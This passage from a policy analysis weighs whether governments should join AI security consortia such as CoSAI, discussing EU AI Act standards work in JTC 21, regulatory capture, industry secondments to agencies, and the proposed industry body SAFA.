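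An official could also get a vote on the governing board without the agency paying anything. The board appoints a few people from organisations that are not sponsors, up to one per workstream, and CoSAI's *Mission and Scope* includes government bodies among those eligible. The steering committee must then choose one of these non-sponsors to represent it on the board, so that no firm has two votes. For an official to take this route, the firms on the board would have to agree to the appointment and the official's own government would have to permit it. An agency that worries about its independence should ask about this before it pays any dues.

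Even this seat takes staff time. Steering committee members who miss two meetings in a row without giving notice or sending a substitute lose their vote until they have attended two more.

### The argument for joining

The case for joining in order to gain influence rests on four claims:

1. Early drafts fix choices that are hard to change later.
2. A government would add public-interest requirements and knowledge of threats that the firms lack or would leave out.
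3. Consortium texts later make their way into formal standards, contracts or law.
4. A government has much more influence over those texts as a member than as an outsider.

If all four are true, a government that stays out will eventually have to accept rules that it could have improved with little effort. But the claim about membership is doubtful, because CoSAI's rules let outsiders write and edit the drafts. Membership would matter more at the Frontier Model Forum, which governments can't join.

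### Do early drafts fix later choices?

The best evidence comes from the EU's AI Act. The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to manage risks and control quality, but it leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission requests these standards from Europe's standards bodies, assesses them, and cites those it approves in the EU's Official Journal. A firm that follows a cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Two of the standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021.

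ISO and its sister body, the IEC, already had a management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, which JTC 21 could draw on. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and also edited JTC 21's work on quality management, according to *Bias baked in* (2025) by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying. The group interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards, one of whom described a big push from US technology companies to use 42001 for the AI Act. The dispute over this delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year.

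The firms did not get their way, because the Commission ruled that 42001 was unsuitable. ISO understands risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. An organisation could follow 42001 and still weigh harm to the public against its own profit. JTC 21 went through the text line by line, keeping what fitted and changing the rest. On 19 October 2026, the Commission announced that it had cited a European standard for quality management in high-risk AI, EN 18286:2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

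This supports only a weaker version of the claim. The early text shaped the debate and delayed Europe by at least a year, but it did not decide the outcome, because a public authority had the power to make the final decision. Without that authority, JTC 21 might well have adopted 42001 unchanged.

The same episode is also a good argument for getting involved early. An expert who worked on both committees told the Observatory that nobody had challenged the definition of risk at ISO until it came up in JTC 21. An official reading the ISO drafts with public safety in mind might have objected years earlier, when the definition was still easy to change. But that official would have needed to be in the drafting group and paying attention.

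### What would a government add?

A cyber agency knows things about attackers that firms don't, but it would have trouble using the most valuable information in CoSAI. OASIS requires projects like CoSAI to hold their technical discussions on publicly visible tools and to archive them. An official therefore couldn't explain that a requirement is needed because a foreign intelligence service is exploiting systems that lack it. The agency could propose the requirement without giving the reason, but other engineers would have to take it on trust. Some would be reluctant to, because the US government has weakened a cryptographic standard before.

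AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AISI and its US counterpart CAISI, can influence standards more easily because they can publish much of what they learn. Anyone drafting guidance for defenders could use AISI's assessment of Claude Mythos, for example, as CoSAI's supply-chain group used the framework from NIST, CAISI's parent agency. But an institute that wants to control how its findings become requirements still has to send someone to the drafting meetings.

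As for public-interest requirements, the European Commission's experience suggests that official reviewers find problems that drafters miss. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft harmonised standard for the AI Act, according to the Commission's February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The officials found problems with the standards' structure and scope, the level of detail in their technical requirements, and how they fitted together.

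Those officials could compare each draft with a law. CoSAI's drafts don't implement any particular law, so an agency would have to bring its own list of requirements. A specific requirement, such as "Agents must keep a log of every action for 90 days", would be useful to the drafters, but a general concern for accountability would not.

### Do consortium texts reach formal standards?

Consortium standards can become ISO standards, as the OpenDocument format did. CoSAI requires its contributors to sign licence agreements partly so that it can "potentially" submit the results to ISO. An ISO standard then has a good chance of being adopted in Europe. In December 2023, 35% of CEN's standards were adopted directly from ISO and 81% of CENELEC's were adopted directly from the IEC, according to CEN-CENELEC figures that the Observatory cites.

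But this long route also gives governments more chances to change the text. If CoSAI submitted its guidance on agents to ISO, a government could work through its national standards body. If CEN then took up the text as a European standard, it would hold a public enquiry and the national bodies would vote on the text. If the standard was meant to support the AI Act, the Commission would also review it. A government that missed CoSAI's drafting stage could still ask for a logging requirement at any of these points, though by then some firms would probably have built their products without one.

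Governments should worry more about CoSAI guidance that never goes to ISO, because a procurement official who urgently needs security requirements for AI agents can download it and paste it into a tender. The best protection is for the cyber agency to read the guidance and tell procurement officials which parts to use.

### Who sits on JTC 21?

A government that avoids consortia because firms dominate them will also find many firms in the formal standards bodies. CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so in January 2025 the Observatory published its own count. It found 143 people by searching LinkedIn for those who mentioned the committee, then adding others described as involved in colleagues' posts or conference profiles.

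| Whom they represented | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55%. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the committee.

The Observatory could not confirm every claim of membership, and people who advertise their committee work on LinkedIn may not be typical of the rest. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200, so the Observatory had found at most about 70% of them. But the Commission acknowledged that industry still made up the majority, and defended this as normal for highly technical work.

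A year later, however, the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It based this on a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025. The Commission did not include a response rate or a breakdown in its reply.

The two results may conflict less than they seem to. The questionnaire may have let consultants describe themselves as independents, and counted that way, the Observatory's sample would also put industry below half, at 38%. Interviewees told the Observatory that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office, and consultants don't have to declare who their clients are. Industry's share therefore depends largely on whether consultants are counted as part of it. CEN-CENELEC's own records can't resolve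 this, because they show which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them.

The headcount also doesn't measure influence. National standards bodies vote on JTC 21's drafts, and a company with offices in several countries can join several of these bodies. One expert recalled that people from seven countries made very similar points and turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although a delegation head must present the position that the national body has agreed. Most members of the national bodies do little. An officer on one national committee told the Observatory that "in practice there are twenty people who keep track of it," and thought that at most five people wrote the standards.

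If this is typical, one or two competent officials with enough time could make a real difference in a national committee, and probably in a CoSAI workstream too.

The Observatory took its complaint to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and adopt rules on balance and openness like those for its own expert groups. The Commission objected that members of those groups must have no conflict of interest, a rule that would exclude the companies that make AI systems. On 25 November 2026 the Ombudsman found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission gives the standards a meaningful review before approving them, but suggested ways to get the standards bodies to be more open.

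CoSAI is unusually easy to observe. Its mailing list archives are public, and OASIS requires a public note of the outcome of every board and steering committee meeting, whereas the public can't read JTC 21's minutes. But JTC 21 has to satisfy the Commission before its standards have any legal effect, and CoSAI has no such check.

### What can a government do from outside?

The Commission has no vote in JTC 21. In February 2026 it had seven officials registered there as observers. They attend meetings, explain what the law requires and warn the experts when a draft looks likely to fail, but they don't write any of it. The experts take their advice seriously because the Commission can refuse to cite the finished standard. If it refuses, it can write its own "common specifications" instead. Member states and the European Parliament can also object to a standard after the Commission has cited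 it.

A cyber agency could copy this arrangement in CoSAI. It would send someone to the workstream on agents, explain early what government buyers will need, and decide at the end whether to recommend the result. It would not need to vote for a text it might later have to reject.

But it is hard to refuse a standard when there is nothing to replace it. The Commission first asked for its AI standards in May 2023, and the quality management standard was not ready to cite until October 2026. In the meantime, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delays and might have to issue guidance to fill the gaps. The EU also amended the AI Act in 2026, and the Act will now take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). A regulator facing a deadline may accept a mediocre standard because a better one would take another two years. EUbusiness'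 *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the Commission has since proposed speeding up the whole system and giving smaller companies more representation.

Procurement is quicker, because a government can decide what to put in its own contracts. CoSAI publishes its documents under a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt them if they credit the source. If CoSAI's guidance on agents came out without the logging requirement, a ministry could copy the guidance into its tender, add the requirement, and make suppliers comply.

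How well this works depends on how much the government buys. A supplier will probably add a log to win a contract with the US Department of Defense. If a small country is the only customer asking for one, the supplier may charge extra or not bid. The small country therefore has more to gain from getting the requirement into CoSAI's text, where it would reach every firm that follows the guidance. The country needs an engineer with time to spare and a signed licence agreement to do this, but not a vote on the board.

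## Can closeness to the firms distort a government's judgement?

Closeness to the firms can distort a government's judgement, but joining a consortium like CoSAI would probably add less to the risk than dealing directly with a single firm. The most troubling cases from 2026 involve Anthropic and the US government, which were working closely together while fighting each other. A consortium doesn't seem to have played a part in any of them. An agency that avoids the firms also takes a risk, because it may make rules for technology it doesn't understand.

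### Conflict of interest, capture and cooperation

An official or agency has a conflict of interest when a second interest could sway how it carries out its public duty. For example, an official who helps choose AI suppliers and hopes to work for one of them next year has a conflict, even if every choice so far has been right.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as an outcome in which industry influence leads to a policy that goes against the public interest. This excludes bad rules that officials came up with on their own and good rules that firms lobbied for.

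Other definitions are much broader. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who describes capture as the process by which special interests affect any form of state intervention. By that definition, an agency that corrected a mistake because Cisco pointed it out would be captured. The narrower definition is more useful because some influence is the purpose of joining a consortium. Most contact between agencies and firms is ordinary cooperation, such as the help companies gave CISA with its playbook on AI security incidents.

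Suppose the cyber agency in the earlier example puts its logging requirement into a government tender, the suppliers object, and the agency drops it. The suppliers got what they wanted, but they may have been right that the logs would cost too much. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who argues that a rule that matches one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture.

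An investigator would need to know what the agency's own engineers had advised, whether anyone had checked the suppliers' figures, and whether the agency would have dropped the requirement anyway. Strong evidence that closeness had distorted the decision would be a memo that described the logs as cheap and essential, followed by a supplier's hint that it might end the agency's early access to a model. A record of friendly meetings would be weak evidence, since an agency that decided well would have one too.

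Capture is especially hard to see when it leads a government to do nothing. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed firms using AI policy against competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, also finds that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. It adds that hospitals, lawyers, media companies and many others would also lobby such a regulator. That is a fair point about a regulator, but few of those groups take part in a security consortium, so an official there would mostly hear from technology firms.

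### What the studies found

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with people at American universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They showed each interviewee a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

| Channel | What it means | Interviews naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems officials work on and how they define them | 15 |
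| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Releasing some facts and withholding others | 9 |
| Status | Officials deferring to people with technical or social prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing journalists or what they publish | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, or gifts to officials | 4 |
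| Procedural obstruction | Stalling a committee or an agency | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |

Five more channels, including the "revolving door" of staff moving between firms and government, came up in three to six interviews each.

These numbers show how many interviews a channel came up in, not how much it changed policy, and lobbying is easier to notice than a shared assumption. The table of channels may also have prompted some of the answers. The researchers did not choose interviewees at random, and they excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Two interviewees had worked in Congress, but the list of roles includes no regulator and nobody from a government testing institute, so the study has little first-hand evidence about agencies like AISI. It also covered only US policy and harmful influence. Despite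 their worries, most interviewees did not think that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

A larger study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. One of the patterns is setting standards in consortia without other relevant stakeholders, which is a reasonable worry about the Frontier Model Forum.

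But the 249 instances are reports of tactics, including public complaints about red tape, and the study doesn't test whether the tactics changed any regulation. A quarter of the articles came from a collection that researchers had compiled specifically on capture. The coding also took a lot of judgement. The two people reading each article chose exactly the same patterns for only 21 of the 100 articles before discussing their disagreements. The study is a good checklist of things to watch for, but it can't be used to estimate how often capture happens.

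### Information and agendas

An agency can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer lets it, so it often has to rely on what the developer says. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that firms take advantage of this mostly by withholding information. One example was OpenAI, which disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

Agencies may also depend on one firm for information about another. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a concern about Fable 5, an Anthropic model that had just gone on general release. The White House very quickly imposed export controls, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, and Anthropic took its models offline. Anthropic replied that other models could do the same things. A journalist told PBS that many security experts who had seen Amazon's report thought the government had overreacted.

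The administration had another reason for the controls besides Amazon's report. It had first threatened them a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had been given access to Mythos, according to the White House account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). None of this is evidence that Amazon captured any officials. But officials with their own testers could have run the same prompts on several models before deciding, and might have learned whether Fable 5 was unusual.

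Of the channels of industry influence, consortium membership would probably affect agenda-setting most. An official who works on CoSAI's drafts two days a week spends that time on problems the firms selected. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue about technical details, because they have more of the data and are better at producing it. An agency could win several of those arguments without noticing that it had stopped asking whether a product should be sold at all.

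ISO's definition of risk is a good example of agenda-setting that could have happened without anyone intending it. The definition went unchallenged until JTC 21 took it up. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that agenda-setting is not always harmful, since a firm that publishes its own safety policy may influence later regulation and also improve safety in the meantime.

### Shared outlook

Officials who meet the same engineers every fortnight and work on the same problems may come to see things as the engineers do. There is little direct evidence of this in AI agencies. Some interviewees said politicians like to be close to famous technology executives, but none thought regulators had come to identify with the AI industry the way some regulators had with the financial industry.

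Hostility towards a firm can also distort a government's judgement, because an official who dislikes the firm may be too quick to believe a bad report about it. The clearest case from 2026 involved bad relations rather than close ones. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic and the administration seemed to "speak in different languages", and Axios reported that personality clashes had contributed to the June dispute. An agency would therefore not improve its judgement by replacing friendly relations with bad ones.

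### Staff who change sides

Most people who have built or tested frontier models learned to do it at a few firms. A government will have trouble finding staff without hiring them, but they may have friends, shares or future jobs at the companies they assess.

People also move from government to industry. Two interviewees independently brought up Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. George Osborne's job at OpenAI is a more ordinary example. Former officials bring contacts and knowledge of how governments make decisions, and officials still in post may treat a firm gently if they hope to work there. The influence on serving officials is harder to prove, because the hope of a job could affect someone who never applies for it.

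CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, shows how difficult it is to manage closeness to the firms. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the department then replaced him with Chris Fall while he was still going through the hiring formalities. A department official said it had decided to go in another direction. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote instead in a letter to the Commerce Secretary that the administration had ousted Burns four days into the job, and that many people believed the reason was its hostility to Anthropic.

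Burns would have had a conflict of interest whenever CAISI tested a Claude model. The department could have asked him to stay out of those tests, although that would have been awkward for the head of a small centre with few major developers to assess. Instead it lost someone who knew how two of the main developers work. Fall left after about three months, as CyberScoop reported in July, and the centre still had no permanent director in mid-August.

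### Engineers inside the agency

A secondment places a firm's staff in the government while the firm still employs them. In early June 2026, for example, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the US National Security Agency (NSA). They were there to adapt Mythos and support its use, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*.

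Many outlets repeated the story, but it is essentially one report with anonymous sources. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* attributes it to "people familiar with the arrangement". *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) adds that two such people told the newspaper Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries like China or Iran.

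Accounts differ on whether the NSA is already using Mythos for offensive operations. The Decoder says it is, while Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026) describes this as unconfirmed. The NSA declined to confirm whether the engineers had any role in live missions, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Expands Glasswing and Places Engineers Inside NSA*. The engineers' placement at the agency is plausible, but what they do there is largely unknown.

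Software companies often send engineers to help important customers, but in the same week President Trump's executive order on AI security told the NSA, the Treasury and CISA to set up classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The agencies must also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026). If the report is right, the NSA relies on one developer's staff to use a powerful tool while helping to set a threshold that affects that developer and its competitors.

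That is a conflict of interest for the agency, even if the engineers never meet the testers. There is no public evidence that the engineers have influenced the tests or the threshold. Showing capture would require evidence that, for example, the NSA had moved the threshold to suit Anthropic against the advice of its own testers.

Outside funding can create a similar problem with people who don't work for a firm. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) reported that a White House adviser had used a little-known law to bring in staff with ties to a nonprofit funded by a major Anthropic investor. Those staff later supported policies that Anthropic also supported, and some critics called the arrangement a conflict of interest. But the staff may have held those views before anyone paid them, so their agreement with Anthropic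 is weak evidence that the money influenced them.

### Gifts of tools and computing

Agencies usually have rules about officials accepting dinners and holidays from firms. It is less obvious how they should treat six months of free access to a model, or free computing time to run it, because the gift goes to the agency rather than to any official. Besides the cost of switching to another supplier, the danger is that staff build their work around the gift and then hesitate to annoy the firm.

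None of these sources documents an AI agency changing a decision because of free tools. The closest evidence is from universities, which often can't afford the computing power to study large models. One of Wei's interviewees said researchers who depend on a company's computers tend to do work useful to the company. Free tools could influence an agency's testers in the same way. If Anthropic offered free computing power for tests of hacking ability but none for tests of a model's honesty, the agency would probably publish more about hacking.

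### Criticising a partner who can end access

Early access to models is mostly voluntary, so a developer can withdraw it. An institute that has waited months for a model may therefore soften a critical paragraph or leave a weakness out of its published report, and outsiders would rarely find out.

The White House's treatment of Anthropic is the best available test of whether wanting access changes how a government behaves. Early in 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company tried to restrict the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous drones. By late April the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the label and use Mythos, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

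Officials apparently wanted the model enough to reconsider. This might have been a correction, if the label was unjustified, or it might have been a government giving up a real security concern to get a better tool. The public evidence doesn't settle which. But wanting access did not make the government unwilling to act against the firm. In June, it imposed export controls on Anthropic in the same month that the NSA was reportedly using the company's engineers.

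A testing institute has less power than the White House and may be more cautious about criticising firms. CAISI has published critical evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, but those models are openly available, so CAISI did not risk losing access to them. A better test of its independence would be to compare drafts of its reports on American partners' models from before and after the partners read them.

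CAISI has had trouble publishing, but the reported pressure came from its own government. In June, Senator Budd wrote about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. In August, the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) cited reports that CAISI had also removed documents about its testing agreements with firms. If those reports are accurate, outsiders have lost one of the few ways to check whether CAISI is too lenient with its partners.

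The firms would have much less to withdraw from a government that joined CoSAI, because the drafts and tools are public anyway, and anyone could see from the archives if an official had suddenly stopped objecting to something. A private exchange of jailbreaks, like the one at the Frontier Model Forum, would carry more risk if it ever admitted governments. An agency that stays out of CoSAI to protect its independence, but accepts restricted models from individual developers, is therefore risking that independence more than it would by joining.

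### Should testing and regulation be separate?

One answer is to have one body work closely with the firms and another enforce the law. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the original British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies without regulatory powers. A firm could show such an institute an unreleased model without showing it to a body that could fine the firm, and the institute could advise regulators on what it learned.

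The arrangement seems to work well for getting access. AISI tested Mythos long before talks with the European Commission, whose AI Office both evaluates and regulates models, had produced any results. But AISI's greater resources also helped, so its lack of powers explains only part of the difference.

Keeping a regulator separate from the firms may not protect a government's judgement. A regulator with 40 lawyers and no model testers, for example, might ask the national institute whether a model's safeguards are adequate. If the institute had found a serious weakness but described it mildly because it wanted to test the developer's next model, the regulator could close the case. The decision would be distorted even though the lawyers had never met the developer and had no conflict of interest, and it would look more independent than it was.

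The United States could easily end up in this position. Senator Budd's letter puts CAISI "at the center" of federal efforts to build up AI research and evaluation. If CAISI can't publish, or keeps losing its directors, an enforcement agency without its own testers will have few places to get a second opinion. The classified tests created by the executive order are another source of expertise, but many regulators and nearly all outside researchers won't be able to see the results. Anthropic engineers also reportedly work at the NSA, which helps run those tests.

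Araujo and colleagues note that putting expertise and regulation in one agency might produce technically better rules and make it easier for outside experts to take part. The people who found a weakness would also be involved in deciding what to do about it. But developers might then tell them less, and industry capture of the combined agency would be worse than capture of a body that only advised an independent regulator. Araujo and colleagues also report a concern that voluntary cooperation through institutes could reduce the appetite for regulation, since ministers can point to the testing as proof that they are acting.

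Separating the regulator from the institute is worthwhile if the regulator can question what the institute tells it. Three or four technical staff who can read the raw results and repeat a few of the tests would probably catch a finding that someone had softened, so the regulator doesn't need to build a second AISI. Without such staff, giving the enforcement powers to a separate body does little for independence.

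### Regulating from a distance

A government could avoid all these channels by keeping away from the firms, but it would then know less about what they do, and firms can benefit from that ignorance without capturing anyone. One of Wei's interviewees described how Facebook let advertisers target housing advertisements by race. In the interviewee's view, firms had broken rules against such practices, in some cases for as long as ten years, because enforcers did not understand what was happening and lacked the capacity to apply old laws to new technology.

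Keeping its distance from AI firms may not reduce a government's reliance on them. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn for help to the dominant technology companies, which have an interest in the answer. An agency with no one who can test a model still has to decide whether to buy it, and may have to rely on the seller's description.

However, people outside the firms also have relevant knowledge. Tran and colleagues studied 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. Companies' comments contained less technical material than other people's, the opposite of what we would expect if companies were capturing regulators by flooding them with it. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. Universities also cited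 research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

This is good evidence that a regulator can get published research without depending on the firms, although it doesn't rule out influence through lobbying or private meetings. But a regulator can't get unpublished information this way. A professor can explain how jailbreaks work but usually can't tell an agency which one works on a model due out next month. The agency has to get that from the developer, and it will judge the answer better if it employs someone who could have found the jailbreak without help.

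## Does government membership favour the largest firms?

Government membership can favour the largest firms if it helps turn a standard those firms wrote into one everyone must follow. The danger is modest in CoSAI, because small firms can edit its drafts and use the results for free. It would be greater in the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to set up, because SAFA would help decide which developers' models need testing. A government seat there would protect smaller competitors only if it gave the government power to change the rules.

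### How a standard can hurt competitors

Suppose a standard for AI agents requires every supplier to run a set of simulated attacks on its product, document the results and pay an outside auditor. Complying costs every firm $2 million a year, whatever its size.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% |
| $100 million | 2% |
| $1 billion | 0.2% |
| $50 billion | 0.004% |

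If every customer pays $10,000 a year, the smallest firm has 1,000 customers and must charge each $2,000 more to recover the cost, while the largest has five million and must charge each 40 cents more. In practice a large firm would have more products to audit, but even 50 times the cost would be only 0.2% of its revenue.

Firms that help write a standard may already meet much of it. Suppose the cyber agency gets its logging requirement into CoSAI's guidance, and the workstream chooses the log format that one sponsor's software already produces. That sponsor has nothing to change, while a start-up may have to rebuild part of its product. The agency might vote for the text without noticing this difference, because the text includes the logging requirement it wanted.

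Patents can have a similar effect. In the 1990s the chip designer Rambus took part in a standards group for computer memory without disclosing patents that it later used to demand royalties from manufacturers. The US Federal Trade Commission ruled in 2006 that this was illegal, but an appeals court overturned the ruling in 2008. The licence agreements that CoSAI's contributors sign make such royalty demands less likely, although they can't bind firms that haven't contributed.

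Attending also takes a larger share of a small firm's engineering time. One engineer attending one day a week uses 4% of that time at a start-up with five engineers, but 0.001% at a company with 20,000. Because CoSAI treats silence as agreement, the start-up may be counted as agreeing to many changes it never saw.

But a standard can also help small firms. If each of the 1,000 customers in the example demanded its own security paperwork, at $3,000 a time, the smallest firm would spend $3 million a year on paperwork. One certificate that they all accepted would save the firm $1 million.

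### What a government's name adds

A firm can ignore a voluntary standard without losing business if its customers don't care about it, but a government's name could make them care. A hospital that can't judge the security of an AI agent might see the national cyber agency on CoSAI's list of sponsors and assume that the agency approves of CoSAI's guidance, even if the agency had voted against it. No government is on that list yet, so the size of this effect is unknown.

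The firms may need the credibility that government membership brings. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue that industry can provide most of the money and staff an AI testing body needs, but not a neutral convener. They expect few people to accept a credential that appears to come from the industry itself. If they are right, a government's membership is valuable to the firms, and the government should ask for changes to the rules before it joins.

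A government can also help a standard become law. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes how this could work in the United States. Developers would form a body and write testing guidelines, CAISI would approve them, and the government would then make compliance a condition of federal contracts. Thomas expects developers that take part early to gain an advantage, because the norms they set are likely to last. This advantage is meant to encourage developers to join, but it also gives firms outside the body reason to worry.

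Government sponsorship might even take away a competitor's legal remedy. Thomas suggests that the president could sponsor an agreement among AI developers that is exempt from antitrust law. The exemption would make it easier to share safety information but harder for an excluded firm to sue.

An agency can give a consortium credibility in these ways without joining it. A ministry that copies CoSAI's guidance into a tender probably helps the sponsors more than an agency that pays dues and attends meetings.

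### From Hassabis's proposal to SAFA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it. In April 2026 Thomas proposed a similar arrangement for AI, and Google adopted the idea in June.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made the best-known version of the proposal on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He called for a US standards body under federal oversight, with independent experts and open-source representatives on its board. Developers would at first volunteer their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers could deploy a frontier model in the United States only if it passed them. The body could also coordinate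 a slowdown in development if the risks became serious enough.

The idea quickly won praise from the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, for a regulator of this kind that would report to the SEC.

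The government's part of the plan then stalled. The White House had drafted an executive order, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new AI oversight, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before it got more involved.

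OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a standards body. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The differences from Hassabis's proposal are large:

| | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported in September |
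|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | Federal | None |
| Testing | By the body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Support for outside testers; the firms had not decided whether SAFA would run its own tests |
| Who must take part | Volunteers at first, later every frontier developer | Undecided |
| Enforcement | No US deployment without passing, once the tests are mandatory | Not set out |
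| Open models | Representatives on the board; non-frontier models exempt | Meta and many open-model developers probably outside the first round |

SAFA would also write rules for reporting safety incidents and certify outside auditors. Its founders considered Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, among others, as leaders, but had not approached everyone on their list. Such former officials could give SAFA some of a government's credibility even if no government took part.

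By early December there was no public sign that SAFA had launched, and no report of a formal role for any government. The White House had meanwhile made its own arrangement with some of the same firms, an accord of voluntary safety commitments that six companies signed on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories included Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Meta and NVIDIA, whose chief executives had opposed new AI oversight.

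*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies agreed in December to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the accord has no penalties for missing these dates. The first auditors will probably start before SAFA can certify anyone. But if the White House later asked for SAFA-certified auditors, SAFA would gain public authority even if no government officials attended its meetings.

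Britain is also willing to help an industry effort. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers its expertise for work on common practices that could later inform formal standards, and says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". This is a reasonable way to share what AISI knows, but it gives smaller developers little protection if the large ones ignore AISI's advice.

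### The case for an industry body

The argument from speed is that new models arrive much faster than federal agencies usually write rules. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) makes this case, although the same outlet published an attack on FINRA a year earlier. A private body could replace an outdated test within weeks. Hassabis suggests updating the tests every quarter at first.

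Thomas uses roughly $1 million a year as a benchmark for a good AI engineer's pay, and doubts that Congress would let civil servants earn that much. Testing large models also takes a lot of computing power. Industry can pay for both, and a government that joined a consortium would get some of the benefit without asking its parliament for the money.

An industry body might also be less exposed to politics. The president can now remove the heads of independent US agencies at will, so Thomas would rely on a nonprofit board that the president can't dismiss. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) likewise prefers independent standard-setting and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. The reported pressure on CAISI to stop publishing its findings makes this a serious argument.

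But Thomas and Hassabis were both arguing for a body with a public supervisor. In finance, the SEC reviews FINRA's rules and keeps authority over the most important decisions (Cato Institute, 2026). SAFA, at least as the firms planned it in September, would have the industry's money and speed but no such supervisor.

### Who pays, and who gets shut out?

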